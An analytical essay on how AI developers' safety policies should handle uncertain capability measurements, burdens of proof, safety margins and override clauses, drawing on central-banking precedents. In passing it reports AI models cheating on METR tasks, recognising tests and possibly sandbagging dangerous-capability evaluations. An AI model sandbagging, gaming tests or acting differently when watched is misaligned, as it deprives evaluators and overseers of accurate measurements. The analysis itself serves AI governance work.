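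Weak elicitation biases the result downwards, and more runs do not correct this bias. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, stressed that its recent results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra show only the model's minimum capabilities. The institute thinks the model can probably do more than the tests showed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

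Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. METR chooses a harness for each model after testing it on a small set of practice tasks. METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, lists a separate measurement from February 2026 that used two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex, as the harness. The harness can affect how often a model succeeds, and METR believes that its prompts, along with the exact wording of the tasks, can also influence how often the model cheats. A different harness might therefore have changed GPT-5.6 Sol's three numbers.

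Once a model reaches the maximum score on a test, the test cannot show how much more the model can do. The AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts, at a typical cost of $168 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released a few months earlier, had solved every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A developer that used this test as its indicator would have seen the score jump from zero to the maximum within one generation of models.

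Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. In November 2026, three researchers reported in METR's notes that recent models were getting better at distinguishing alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, from capability tests, often because an environment looked fake. Their work covered 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. A model that recognises a test of dangerous capability could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

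OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra describes more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspects sandbagging in the biology results. Scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for its High biological threshold and rose slightly on those for its Critical threshold, while one outside evaluator found large improvements and another found both gains and losses. His explanation is a guess, since different tests can disagree for reasons other than sandbagging, but a developer cannot assume that averaging such results will cancel out any bias.

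Other errors make models look more capable than they are. In March 2026, METR found that about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed a popular programming test would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in those companies' real research than METR's measure suggests. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A threshold for replacing researchers depends on the kind of judgement needed to design useful evaluations, so a task length of 40 hours on tidy programming problems could produce a false alarm.

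### Figures that change after the decision

Central banks also have to act on figures that later turn out to be wrong. Taylor had used revised statistics to compare his interest-rate rule with the Fed's decisions. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, recalculated the rule's interest rates from the figures officials had at the time and found that they differed considerably from the rates based on revised data. A one-point revision to inflation changes the rule's interest rate by 1.5 points, so an official who had followed the rule could appear to have ignored it once the data were revised.

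Capability measurements also change when their methods are revised. METR (2026) changed its collection of tasks in January, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 for the length of tasks AI can complete fell from 109 days to 89. METR considered the new collection better but acknowledged that the tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the quantity it was estimating had changed a little. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results.

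By November METR had added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That puts the model almost exactly on the invented 40-hour line. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so longer tasks have not solved the measurement problem.

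A policy should base the finding on the figures available on the day of the decision, and require the developer to publish any later revisions beside them. After half a dozen models, the differences would show how wrong first estimates tend to be. They would not reveal every error, though. Economists eventually agree fairly well on past inflation, but a revised estimate of task length may still rest on tasks that fail to measure the dangerous capability.

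### How probable is probable enough

If officials cannot know whether a model has crossed the threshold, they can still ask whether a crossing is probable enough to act on. Let $p$ be the probability of a crossing given all the evidence, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. If officials find "reached", the expected loss from a false alarm is $(1-p)C_F$. If they find "not reached", the expected loss from a miss is $pC_M$. The finding "reached" loses less when

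$$(1-p)C_F<pC_M,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

If a miss is judged 20 times as bad as a false alarm, officials should treat the threshold as reached when $p$, the probability that the model has crossed it, exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Because only the ratio matters, the developer has to say roughly how many needless delays it would accept to avoid one missed crossing, but it does not have to put a money value on a catastrophe.

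For GPT-5.6 Sol, a little doubt about the scoring is enough to change the finding. When METR scores the cheating as failure, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is 40 hours, which leaves about a 2.5 per cent chance that the true value is higher. An official using only that scoring would find "not reached" under the rule. When METR leaves out the cheated attempts, the chance of a value above 40 hours is roughly 75 per cent, if the errors are about symmetrical on a logarithmic scale below the central estimate. An official who gives the second scoring even a one-in-thirty chance of being right must find "reached", because the combined probability of a value above 40 hours is then 4.9 per cent.

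These probabilities come from the test alone. Strictly, an interval describes how a measuring method behaves, so officials need to combine it with what they knew beforehand. METR did this informally when it used the long-term trend to discount the highest figures. This is sound but easy to abuse, because a trend based on earlier models will make any sudden jump look like a mistake. Officials should therefore write down what they expect before they see the results.

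The rule can also show when to retest. Suppose a false alarm means a needless four-week delay, still counted as a loss of 1, and a one-week retest counts as a loss of 0.25. If the retest would settle the question, it is worth doing when $p$ is between 1.25 and 75 per cent. Below that range, the expected loss from a miss is smaller than the loss from retesting. Above it, the expected loss from a false alarm is smaller, so the developer can start on the safeguards without retesting. Real retests are less conclusive, but the wide range suggests that a developer should usually retest before arguing about a doubtful result.

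### Turning the probability into a safety margin

Officials could calculate $p$ for every model. Alternatively, the drafters could do the calculation once and set the test's cutoff score below the threshold, leaving a safety margin between the two.

METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview gives a realistic idea of the noise. It estimated a task length of at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Assume that the errors are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the measured value follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the true one. A 95 per cent interval spans 1.96 standard deviations on each side, so the standard deviation is

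$$\sigma=\frac{\ln 55-\ln 8.5}{2\times1.96}\approx0.48 .$$

The developer wants to miss no more than 5 per cent of models whose true task length is 40 hours. On a bell curve, 5 per cent of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre, so the line should be at

$$T=40\,e^{-1.645\,\sigma}\approx18\text{ hours}.$$

A model with a task length of 18 hours is a little over one doubling short of the 40-hour threshold. If task length doubles every four months, the rule will typically trigger about four and a half months before the model's successors reach the threshold. With the newer estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, it will trigger about four months before they do.

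The margin changes with the cost ratio. The table assumes the same measurement error and that, before the test, officials had no reason to favour one task length over another on a logarithmic scale. Under these assumptions, the 5 per cent miss rate and the cost rule's 5 per cent probability give the same line.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Probability that triggers the rule | Line on the test | Typical lead time |
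|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 40 hours | None |
| 4 times | 20% | 27 hours | 2.3 months |
| 20 times | About 5% | 18 hours | 4.5 months |
| 100 times | About 1% | 13 hours | 6.4 months |

A lead of four and a half months is useful if the developer needs that long to build the safeguards, but a serious drawback if the response is a halt. Better measurement would shorten the lead. With about four times as many independent tasks, the developer could halve $\sigma$ and move its line from 18 to 27 hours, which would gain it more than two months. A margin that depends on measurement error therefore gives a company an incentive to test well, which a margin fixed at, say, half the threshold does not.

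The calculation is less exact than it looks. Mythos Preview's interval extends further above 16 hours than below it, and if the developer uses the upper side to estimate the error, the line drops to about 14 hours. The error also grows as models approach the hardest tasks, so a margin copied from an older model would be too small. METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, was 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom. The top is 6.5 times the bottom for Mythos Preview and 8 times for GPT-5.6 Sol on the usual scoring.

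A more serious problem with a line at 18 hours is that METR could not have reliably measured whether a model had crossed it. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A developer has to make sure that its test remains reliable well beyond the line, and commission longer tasks before it needs them.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason for caution about margins measured in hours. He reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. At longer times the relation is close to the usual assumption,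 which supports using one margin there, but that margin would not suit a threshold of half an hour.

Models also improve between tests. If the developer tests every three months and task length doubles every four months, the task length of a model just under the line can grow by 68 per cent before the next test. To keep the same protection, the developer would have to lower the line from 18 hours to about 11. Claude Opus 4.6 would have crossed that line in February 2026 at 12 hours, nine months before METR's update put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. Each precaution is reasonable, but together they can trigger a rule most of a year early, so testing more often may be better than widening the margin further.

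A margin protects only against errors of the size that the drafters measured. GPT-5.6 Sol's usual score of 11.3 hours is below 18, so the finding under a rule with that margin would still have been "not reached". The score with cheating counted as success is 24 times higher, a gap too large for any tolerable margin to cover. The Zero Energy test poses a different problem, because a margin gives warning only if scores rise gradually. For cases like these, the drafters need to allow a third finding, "unresolved", which keeps the stronger safeguards in place until the developer has repaired the test or a fixed deadline has passed. If the deadline passes first, the finding should become "reached", because otherwise the developer would gain from leaving the test broken.

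### Three burdens of proof

Few policies mention probabilities, but most imply through their wording how likely it must be that a model has crossed a threshold before the policy requires action. A policy might ask for the best estimate of the model's capability, for proof that the model has crossed the threshold, or for evidence that rules out a crossing. The evidence on biological weapons shows how much this choice matters.

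*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of constructing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group. That is about four people against five, so the difference is almost no evidence of whether AI access helped or hindered them.

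Combining the results of the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have hindered people, helped them slightly or more than doubled their chances.

Suppose a policy sets its threshold at a doubling (a figure invented for this example). A rule based on the best estimate returns "not reached", because 1.4 is below 2. A rule that requires proof of a crossing also returns "not reached", because the interval does not lie entirely above 2. A rule that requires proof that the threshold has not been crossed returns "reached", because the interval does not lie entirely below 2 either. If the threshold were any help at all, meaning 1 instead of 2, even the result based on the best estimate would depend on the outcome chosen. Completion of the whole sequence suggests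 that the AI hurt performance, while the combined tasks suggest that it helped.

Each burden of proof implies a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. A policy that follows the best estimate triggers action when the probability of a crossing is about 50 per cent, which treats the two errors as equally bad. With a 95 per cent interval, requiring proof of a crossing means waiting until the probability reaches 97.5 per cent, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss. Requiring officials to rule out a crossing means acting at 2.5 per cent, which treats a miss as 39 times as bad as a false alarm. People often ask for "proof" because it sounds rigorous, but nobody who fears a catastrophe would knowingly choose the ratio it implies.

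The acceleration of AI research at Anthropic is another case of this kind. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarises a November 2026 investigation in which METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. The 95 per cent interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling. The table lists this estimate with the other results. Its probabilities are rough and assume errors that are regular on a logarithmic scale.

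| Evidence | Line | Chance of being above it | Best estimate | Proof of crossing | Failure to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, 1.4 times (0.74 to 2.62) | 2 times | 13% | Not reached | Not reached | Reached |
| Anthropic's acceleration, 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | 2 times | 40% | Not reached | Not reached | Reached |
| Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | 40 hours | 7% to 10% | Not reached | Not reached | Reached |
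| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure, 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 40 hours | 2.5% | Not reached | Not reached | Borderline |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 40 hours | 75% | Reached | Not reached | Reached |

None of these results proves that the threshold was crossed, and only one has a best estimate clearly above it. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, four of the five would count as "reached". The burden of proof therefore matters more than most of the measurements, and if a policy doesn't specify it, whoever writes the report decides whether the threshold was reached.

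A threshold's wording can matter even when people agree on the numbers. Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company "observes or expects" and requires only a plausible link to automation. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, from her reading of the investigation and Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have crossed the threshold already. Someone who compares 1.9 with 2 would disagree, even if they accepted all of METR's figures.

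### Findings made as a precaution

In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under its ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger the way it had for every earlier model. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High biological and chemical capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary.

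Both decisions are easy to defend because a false alarm would have done much less harm than a miss. Neither company had to withhold its product. Anthropic added filters against a narrow range of dangerous requests and stronger protection for the model's files. A false alarm would have wasted that work and blocked some legitimate biologists, while a miss could have contributed to many deaths. With harms that unequal, a 2 or 3 per cent probability that a model has crossed the threshold is enough to justify such safeguards.

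The laboratory trial tested models from the same period, but it cannot show whether these were false alarms. Its estimate leaves about a 13 per cent chance of a doubling, and neither company had defined "significant" or "meaningful" help as a doubling. The novices also worked on harmless tasks for a few weeks, while a determined group could take much longer. The trial is evidence against the more alarming claims about mid-2025 models, because it would almost certainly have detected a tenfold improvement. It is weaker evidence about later models, which are more capable.

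### Whether "cannot rule out" ends by always firing

Critics of this burden of proof can point out that some doubt always remains. Testers can always imagine better elicitation, models are learning to recognise tests, and the hardest tests saturate soon after anyone builds them. If the developer must rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, eventually every new model will fail, and failing will no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

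The laboratory trial supports this objection. If AI help had made no difference and 6.6 per cent of both groups had completed the sequence, the upper end of the interval would still have been above a threefold improvement, because each group had only about 76 people. The trial could not have ruled out a doubling on its main outcome, whatever the truth. The researchers would have needed about 460 people in each group for a good chance of doing so. A policy that demanded such proof after a trial of this size would have fixed the finding in advance.

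Still, companies that take precautions do sometimes find that a model does not meet a threshold. In the report that thezvi discusses, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement but the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. A precautionary finding can also turn out to be early rather than wrong. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, and less than four weeks later it found that Astra had reached that level.

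When a capability grows quickly, most false alarms will soon become justified. A rule that triggers at 18 hours does so too early for a model at 20 hours, but that model's successors will probably reach 40 hours within about four months. If the rule then triggers for every new frontier model, that is because the models really have crossed the threshold. The objection is stronger for biological risk, where nobody knows how fast the danger is growing and a precaution could stay in place for years without anyone learning whether it was needed.

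It is also stronger when the response is a halt, since a company will not keep a rule that stops every release. Drafters can set a low probability threshold for extra tests and security and a higher one for stopping work. If they judged a miss only four times as bad as a needless halt, the threshold for a halt would be 20 per cent. They should lower that figure for dangers that could kill very many people, even though the rule would then trigger more halts.

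Before adopting a "cannot rule out" standard, the drafters should work out which result would show that a model has not crossed the threshold, and whether anyone could obtain it in the time available. They should write that result into the policy, so that a precautionary finding can end once someone obtains it. If no feasible test could produce it, they should require the safeguards for all new models and use the trigger only for a higher threshold that they can still measure.

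## Writing the override clause

Even a trigger rule that treats uncertainty carefully will sometimes require something that everyone involved can see is wrong. A company with no permitted way to depart from the rule will then probably amend it, but if departing carries no penalty, the rule is only advice. Susanne Lohmann studied the middle course for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but can still overrule the banker by accepting a penalty. She found that the best penalty is above zero but not so high that the government could never overrule the banker.

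### What an override should cost

A simplified version of the model takes only a few lines. Suppose a rule orders a four-month delay, and an official who knows the whole case can see that the right delay is $x$ months shorter. Following the rule causes a loss of $x^2$, so large errors matter much more than small ones. An override lets her set the delay herself but costs her $c$ in the same units. If she wants only what is best, she overrides when

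$$x^2>c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x>\sqrt{c}.$$

With $c=4$, she leaves the rule alone unless it is wrong by more than two months.

Now suppose she wants the model released $b$ months sooner than is right, perhaps because her bonus depends on it. A delay that is too long by $x$ seems to her too long by $x+b$, so she overrides when

$$x>\sqrt{c}-b .$$

If $b=1$, the bar falls from two months to one. To restore it to two, the cost has to rise to 9, because $\sqrt{9}-1=2$.

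That small bias has a large effect on how often she overrides. If the rule's errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one month, an unbiased official would shorten the delay for about 2 models in 100, and the biased official for about 16. Roughly six in seven of her overrides are ones an unbiased colleague would not make. She also shortens the delay too much when she does override, setting one and a half months when the right delay is two and a half. A clause therefore has to limit what an override can do as well as how easily an official can make one.

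If a higher override cost $c$ applies in both directions, it makes the biased official less likely to lengthen a delay that is too short. When the delay is $x$ months too short, she sees an error of only $x-b$, so she lengthens it only when $x>\sqrt{c}+b$.

| Cost of shortening the delay | Cost of lengthening it | She shortens it when it is too long by more than | She lengthens it when it is too short by more than |
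|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 month | 3 months |
| 9 | 9 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 9 | 1 | 2 months | 2 months |

Raising both penalties to 9 stops her from relaxing the rule too readily but makes her even slower to tighten it. If the drafters want her to override the rule only when its delay is wrong by more than $t$ months in either direction, they should set the penalty at $(t+b)^2$ for relaxing it and $(t-b)^2$ for tightening it, where $b$ is her bias. If $b$ is larger than $t$, no penalty for tightening is low enough. With $b=3$, for example, she would not lengthen a delay that was two months too short even if there were no penalty, so somebody else needs the power to do it.

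The model assumes that the drafters know the bias and that it stays constant, but in practice it grows when a rival launches a product. If $b$ rises from 1 to 3, a cost of 9 gives a bar of zero, so the official shortens every delay that is even slightly too long. Drafters who set the cost in a quiet year will probably set it too low for a week when a rival launches a product.

It also assumes that the official knows $x$. She has only an estimate, and if her evidence is as noisy as the rule, the best guess lies about halfway between her estimate and the rule. If her evidence suggests that the delay is two months too long, she should then conclude that it is about one month too long. The squared loss also simplifies by treating a delay two months too short as no worse than one two months too long. For a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, relaxing the rule should be harder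 than the formula suggests.

Officials can also avoid the burden of an override by changing the finding instead. GovAI reports that one justification for Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite was that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, since doing so could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. Making overrides harder gives officials more reason to change the finding, so the clause works only if somebody also protects the tests and weights used to reach that finding.

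In Lohmann's full model, though not in the simple version, the central banker knows that the government will overrule him in an extreme case, so he gives way just enough to prevent it, and the government never uses its power. Evaluators at an AI company could behave in the same way, softening a finding that they expect their superiors to reject. If a company has never overridden its rule, the rule may be good, or staff may have learned to avoid findings that would prompt an override.

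### Who may override, and on what grounds

The person who is allowed to relax the rule should have as little to gain from the release as possible. The Decoder reports that under OpenAI's framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but management, which has the largest $b$, makes the final decision. The head of safety would be a better choice, with a countersignature from outside the company.

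For caution, the clause should do the opposite and let any one of several people impose a hold without asking the others. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers a pause appropriate, even if its policy does not require one. This keeps pausing easy for the company's leaders, but it does not help a head of security who wants a pause that they do not want. If the model is right, she is the person the clause should empower.

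Most bail judges and hiring managers who overrule formulas have a poor record, which is a reason to keep the grounds for relaxing the rule narrow. The official should have to point to a "broken leg", meaning a fact the rule does not take into account, such as leaked test answers. A fact the drafters knew when they set the threshold, such as that delays cost money, should not qualify, because they have already given it whatever weight they thought it deserved.

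An honest doubt should be enough to justify tightening. Requiring stronger grounds can make the power useless, even when those grounds look reasonable. According to Common Dreams (2026), Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI objected to an industry draft of a federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted in October 2026. The draft would have restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. An agency could rarely prove that about an unreleased model, so it could rarely act.

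### Signatures, reasons and expiry

Requiring a second signature makes an override harder to obtain and catches some mistakes, provided the second person is independent. Suppose any one reviewer approves 90 per cent of good overrides and 30 per cent of bad ones. If two reviewers judge separately and both must approve, they pass 81 per cent of the good overrides and 9 per cent of the bad ones. If the second reviewer works for the first and always agrees with her, the figures stay at 90 and 30 per cent.

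Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a clause of this kind. If a model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards but the company was unable to put them in place, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both officers worked for the company, though, and neither the board nor the Trust had to approve the plan.

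The stated reasons should go to someone who understands the subject and can refuse the override. Anthropic's trustees have moved closer to this role since version 3.2 of the company's policy took effect in April 2026. They can now ask for an outside review of a risk report, and they approve the company's choice of reviewers. They could take on the same role for overrides. An official who wants to relax the rule should submit her reasons before the override takes effect, but one who wants to tighten it should act first and submit them afterwards.

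An override also needs an expiry date, because otherwise it in effect becomes the new rule. For example, under Britain's Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury may by order give the Bank directions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. An AI developer could let each override lapse after 60 days or at the next test, whichever comes first, and allow one renewal. An official who needs a third period should have to argue for amending the rule, which follows a slower timetable.

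Publication is harder, since a full explanation of why a model cannot help build a weapon might help someone build one. The company can publish the fact of the override, its direction and the reason for it within days, and file the technical evidence confidentially. TheZvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside its scaling policy, and takes this as a sign that the company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". The clause should therefore require a single document, which the company could redact for publication but not replace with a milder version.

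### Whether stated reasons discipline anyone

Company law offers a long-running example of requiring reasons for departing from a rule. Since the early 1990s, listed British companies have had to follow a governance code or explain publicly why they do not, a system known as "comply or explain". The code says, for example, that the same person should not be both chief executive and chair of the board. Shareholders are supposed to judge the explanations.

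Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, examined how 245 large non-financial companies had used the code from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave stock explanations that revealed little about their own circumstances, and in nearly one case in five they gave none. MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, found that investors seemed to tolerate departures when a company's shares had done well. That is discouraging for AI, because overrides that release very profitable models are the ones that most need hostile scrutiny.

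*One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (Arcot and Bruno, 2007) found that the companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons of their own outperformed the rest, including those that complied fully. This does not prove that the departures helped, because well-run companies may also write better explanations. But it suggests that a specific explanation carries information and that a reader can treat vagueness as a warning.

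Under the later versions of the code, a company explaining a departure should set out the background, give a clear rationale, describe how it is dealing with any added risk and, if the departure is temporary, state when it expects to comply. Drafters of an AI policy could copy this list almost unchanged. They should also require the explanation to include a result that would prove the official wrong, which is usually possible for a claim that a test is faulty, though rarely for a company's choice of chair.

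When bank regulators depart from the Basel buffer guide, readers have more information about the decision. Every quarter, European Union law requires national authorities to publish the guide's figure, the credit gap behind it and a justification for the rate they choose, whether or not they follow the guide. Most override clauses require an explanation only for a departure, so an official who does nothing at 58 per cent does not have to explain why.

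Having to explain overrides has not kept regulators close to the formula. In November 2017 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the British buffer to 1 per cent, although the formula gave zero because credit was far below its trend. The committee argued that banks should hold some buffer even when risks are ordinary. Other authorities reached the same view, and in 2022 the Basel Committee said it supported them. The regulators' reasons thus exposed a fault in the formula, and practice changed. But these overrides all went towards caution, so we can learn little from them about whether having to explain an override would stop a regulator who wanted to be lax.

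The United States considered a much tougher duty in the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization (FORM) Act, which passed the House of Representatives in November 2015. Within 48 hours of each policy meeting, the Federal Reserve would have had to send Congress the rule it was using to set interest rates. The Fed could have chosen its own rule, but it would have had to compare that rule with a "reference policy rule", which was the Taylor rule with its original coefficients, and justify any departure in detail. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would have checked whether the Fed had complied. If the Fed had not, its chair would have had to testify, and the auditors would have reviewed the Fed's conduct of monetary policy.

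Janet Yellen, who then chaired the Fed, objected in a letter to House leaders that the bill would bring short-term political pressure into decisions about interest rates. She also argued that following the reference rule would have meant much higher rates during the slow recovery from the 2008 crisis, and far fewer jobs. The bill would have let the Fed depart from the rule as long as it explained why, but a duty to explain raises $c$, which is harmful when the rule is often wrong. The Taylor rule assumes that interest rates should normally be 2 points above inflation, which many economists thought too high by 2015, so the Fed would have had to defend a departure at nearly every meeting. The Senate never passed the bill.

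Her other objection is that readers with a stake in the decision can use the explanation to press for the outcome they want. Members of Congress have a stake in low interest rates before an election, much as an AI company's directors have a stake in a release. This is a reason to send an AI developer's explanation to a technical body, and a weaker reason not to require one at all.

The Fed has since made a similar comparison voluntarily. From July 2017, its regular reports to Congress usually included a section on what several simple rules implied for interest rates. Whatever the motive, the Fed left this section out of its February 2022 report, when readers most needed the explanation. Consumer prices were rising by more than 7 per cent a year, and the Fed's rate was still near zero, while the rules implied a far higher one. The section returned in June.

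AI companies' explanations have so far been voluntary. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it listed its departures from the policy and gave a reason for each. Besides the late tests and weak elicitation, it admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin it had promised, because its techniques could not support such a prediction with confidence. It responded in part by extending the testing interval from three months to six. This candour was useful, and few companies have matched it, but the explanations came after the departures, and no reader had the power to reject them.

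### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted a rival's behaviour as a ground for override, which a strict clause would exclude. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

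The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode on slowing AI down, paraphrases it as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." This leaves out the clause's conditions, which partly meet the terms of a proper override but lack an expiry date and an outside reader who could refuse it. The clause also cannot release OpenAI from the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers models under the European Union's AI Act, notes that the company's own framework sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. OpenAI can relax only those extra requirements.

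Anthropic had a similar provision in a footnote to its policy, which let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, called the footnote worrisome and argued that competing companies should never have the discretion to abandon vital safeguards. He wanted government to regulate those safeguards instead.

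The 2026 rewrite reversed the approach in the footnote. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has promised to follow the recommendations only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

The change reverses the burden of proof. Under the footnote, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only if it established that a rival was careless, so the safeguards stayed in place when nobody knew what the rival was doing. Under the present policy, the stricter safeguards bind Anthropic only if it is confident that its rivals are careful, so they don't apply when it doesn't know. It usually won't know, because companies know little about one another's internal safeguards.

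In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi says the main change is that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first. Participants in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about how new this was. One pointed out that earlier writing on if-then commitments had discussed escape clauses. Another thought it would be odd to read the promise to delay "if needed" as containing an unstated exception for when rivals were not delaying. An exception that readers have to infer is the worst kind, because the company can claim it exists whenever that is convenient.

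Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. This is persuasive for some kinds of misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so a second weak model adds little to the danger. The argument is much less persuasive for a model that might escape its developer's control or be stolen. If two companies each have a 1 per cent chance of that happening, the second company nearly doubles the total risk.

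Even where models substitute for one another, small relaxations add up. If four developers in turn each raise the overall risk by 5 per cent, and each honestly judges its own contribution not to be meaningful, the total rises by more than a fifth. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its competitor slows this process but doesn't stop it, because each company can settle for safeguards only slightly stronger than the last company's. A defensible competitor clause would cover only the routes to harm on which models are substitutes, and would measure the added risk from the level before any developer relaxed its safeguards.

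### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a rule with an override that makes it stricter. According to Diario TI's summary of his essay, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists this speed limit as one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in companies, and rules on the overall pace of development. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

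Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it may grow longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that he argues even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

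| Provision | What applies by default | What can change it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI's own requirements | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's footnote, 2025 | Anthropic's required safeguards | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic's own plan | Confidence that relevant rivals follow the stricter recommendations | Anthropic |
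| Amodei's proposed law | A wait of 60 to 90 days | An extension | A qualified agency |
| Anthropic's own wait | A wait of 14 days | A change to the experiment | Anthropic |

Amodei's proposal is the only one of the five that gives the decision to someone other than the developer. It also needs very little measurement, because the wait would begin when a model is much more capable than its predecessor, and nobody would have to prove that it had crossed a specific threshold.

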